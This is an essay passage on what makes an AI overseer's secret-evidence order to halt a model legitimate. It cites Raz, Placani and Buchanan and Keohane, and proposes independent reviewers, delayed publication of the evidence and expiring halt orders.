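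Raz held that people must be able to find out, by reasonable inquiry, that an authority meets the conditions for legitimacy. This requirement applies to the authority as a whole, so an order can bind staff even if they cannot see the evidence for it. They can judge the overseer by its earlier decisions, its members' qualifications and its procedures. An overseer giving its first order has no earlier decisions, so staff have to rely on the other two.

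Placani doubts that meeting Raz's conditions proves an authority legitimate. She argues that it gives people, at most, a reason to act as if the authority were legitimate. An overseer may need no more than that for a short halt. She mentions the philosopher Michael Bratman's example of someone who believes that a very tall ladder is stable but checks it before climbing, because a fall would be so bad. An engineer can likewise believe that a model is safe and still accept a halt while somebody checks.

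Buchanan and Keohane favor a very strong presumption of openness, which good reasons can overcome. They argue that public discussion can correct the harms of too much openness, but that the public has no democratic way to respond to secret decisions by unaccountable officials. Discussion cannot make people forget how to build a weapon, so the overseer has good reason to keep the trick itself secret. The presumption still applies to everything else, and the overseer can publish what kind of harm it fears, which standard the model failed, how many testers reproduced the result and who made the decision.

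Buchanan and Keohane point out that a buyer can reasonably suspect a used car if the seller will not let a mechanic examine it. The mechanic only has to tell the buyer whether the car is sound. Similarly, if an overseer orders a halt based on secret evidence, independent experts could examine the evidence and announce only whether it justifies the halt.

The more often reviewers would reject an unjustified halt, the more their approval should reassure staff. Suppose staff think there is a 50% chance that a halt is justified. If reviewers approve 90% of justified halts and 20% of unjustified ones, their approval raises that chance to about 82%. If they approve every halt, it stays at 50%. The overseer should therefore not be the only one who chooses the reviewers, and the reviewers must be free to disagree publicly. Letting staff nominate one of them would give the most skeptical employees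 a reason to believe the verdict.

The overseer could also promise to publish the evidence later. This works well for a security flaw that engineers can repair within weeks, but badly for a weapon recipe that may stay dangerous for decades. The overseer should set the publication date when it gives the order, and someone else should decide on any postponement, because an overseer that has made an embarrassing mistake will be tempted to keep delaying. Knowing that others will eventually read the evidence should also make the overseer more careful about giving the order.

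An overseer's order to halt a model could expire after, say, 30 days unless the reviewers renew it. The overseer would then have to keep justifying the order, and a mistaken halt would hold up staff and users for a month instead of a year. However, executives might wait for the deadline without fixing the model, which would then be no safer when the halt expired. For a danger this serious, it would be better to bring in new reviewers at the deadline and keep the model off the market until they decide.
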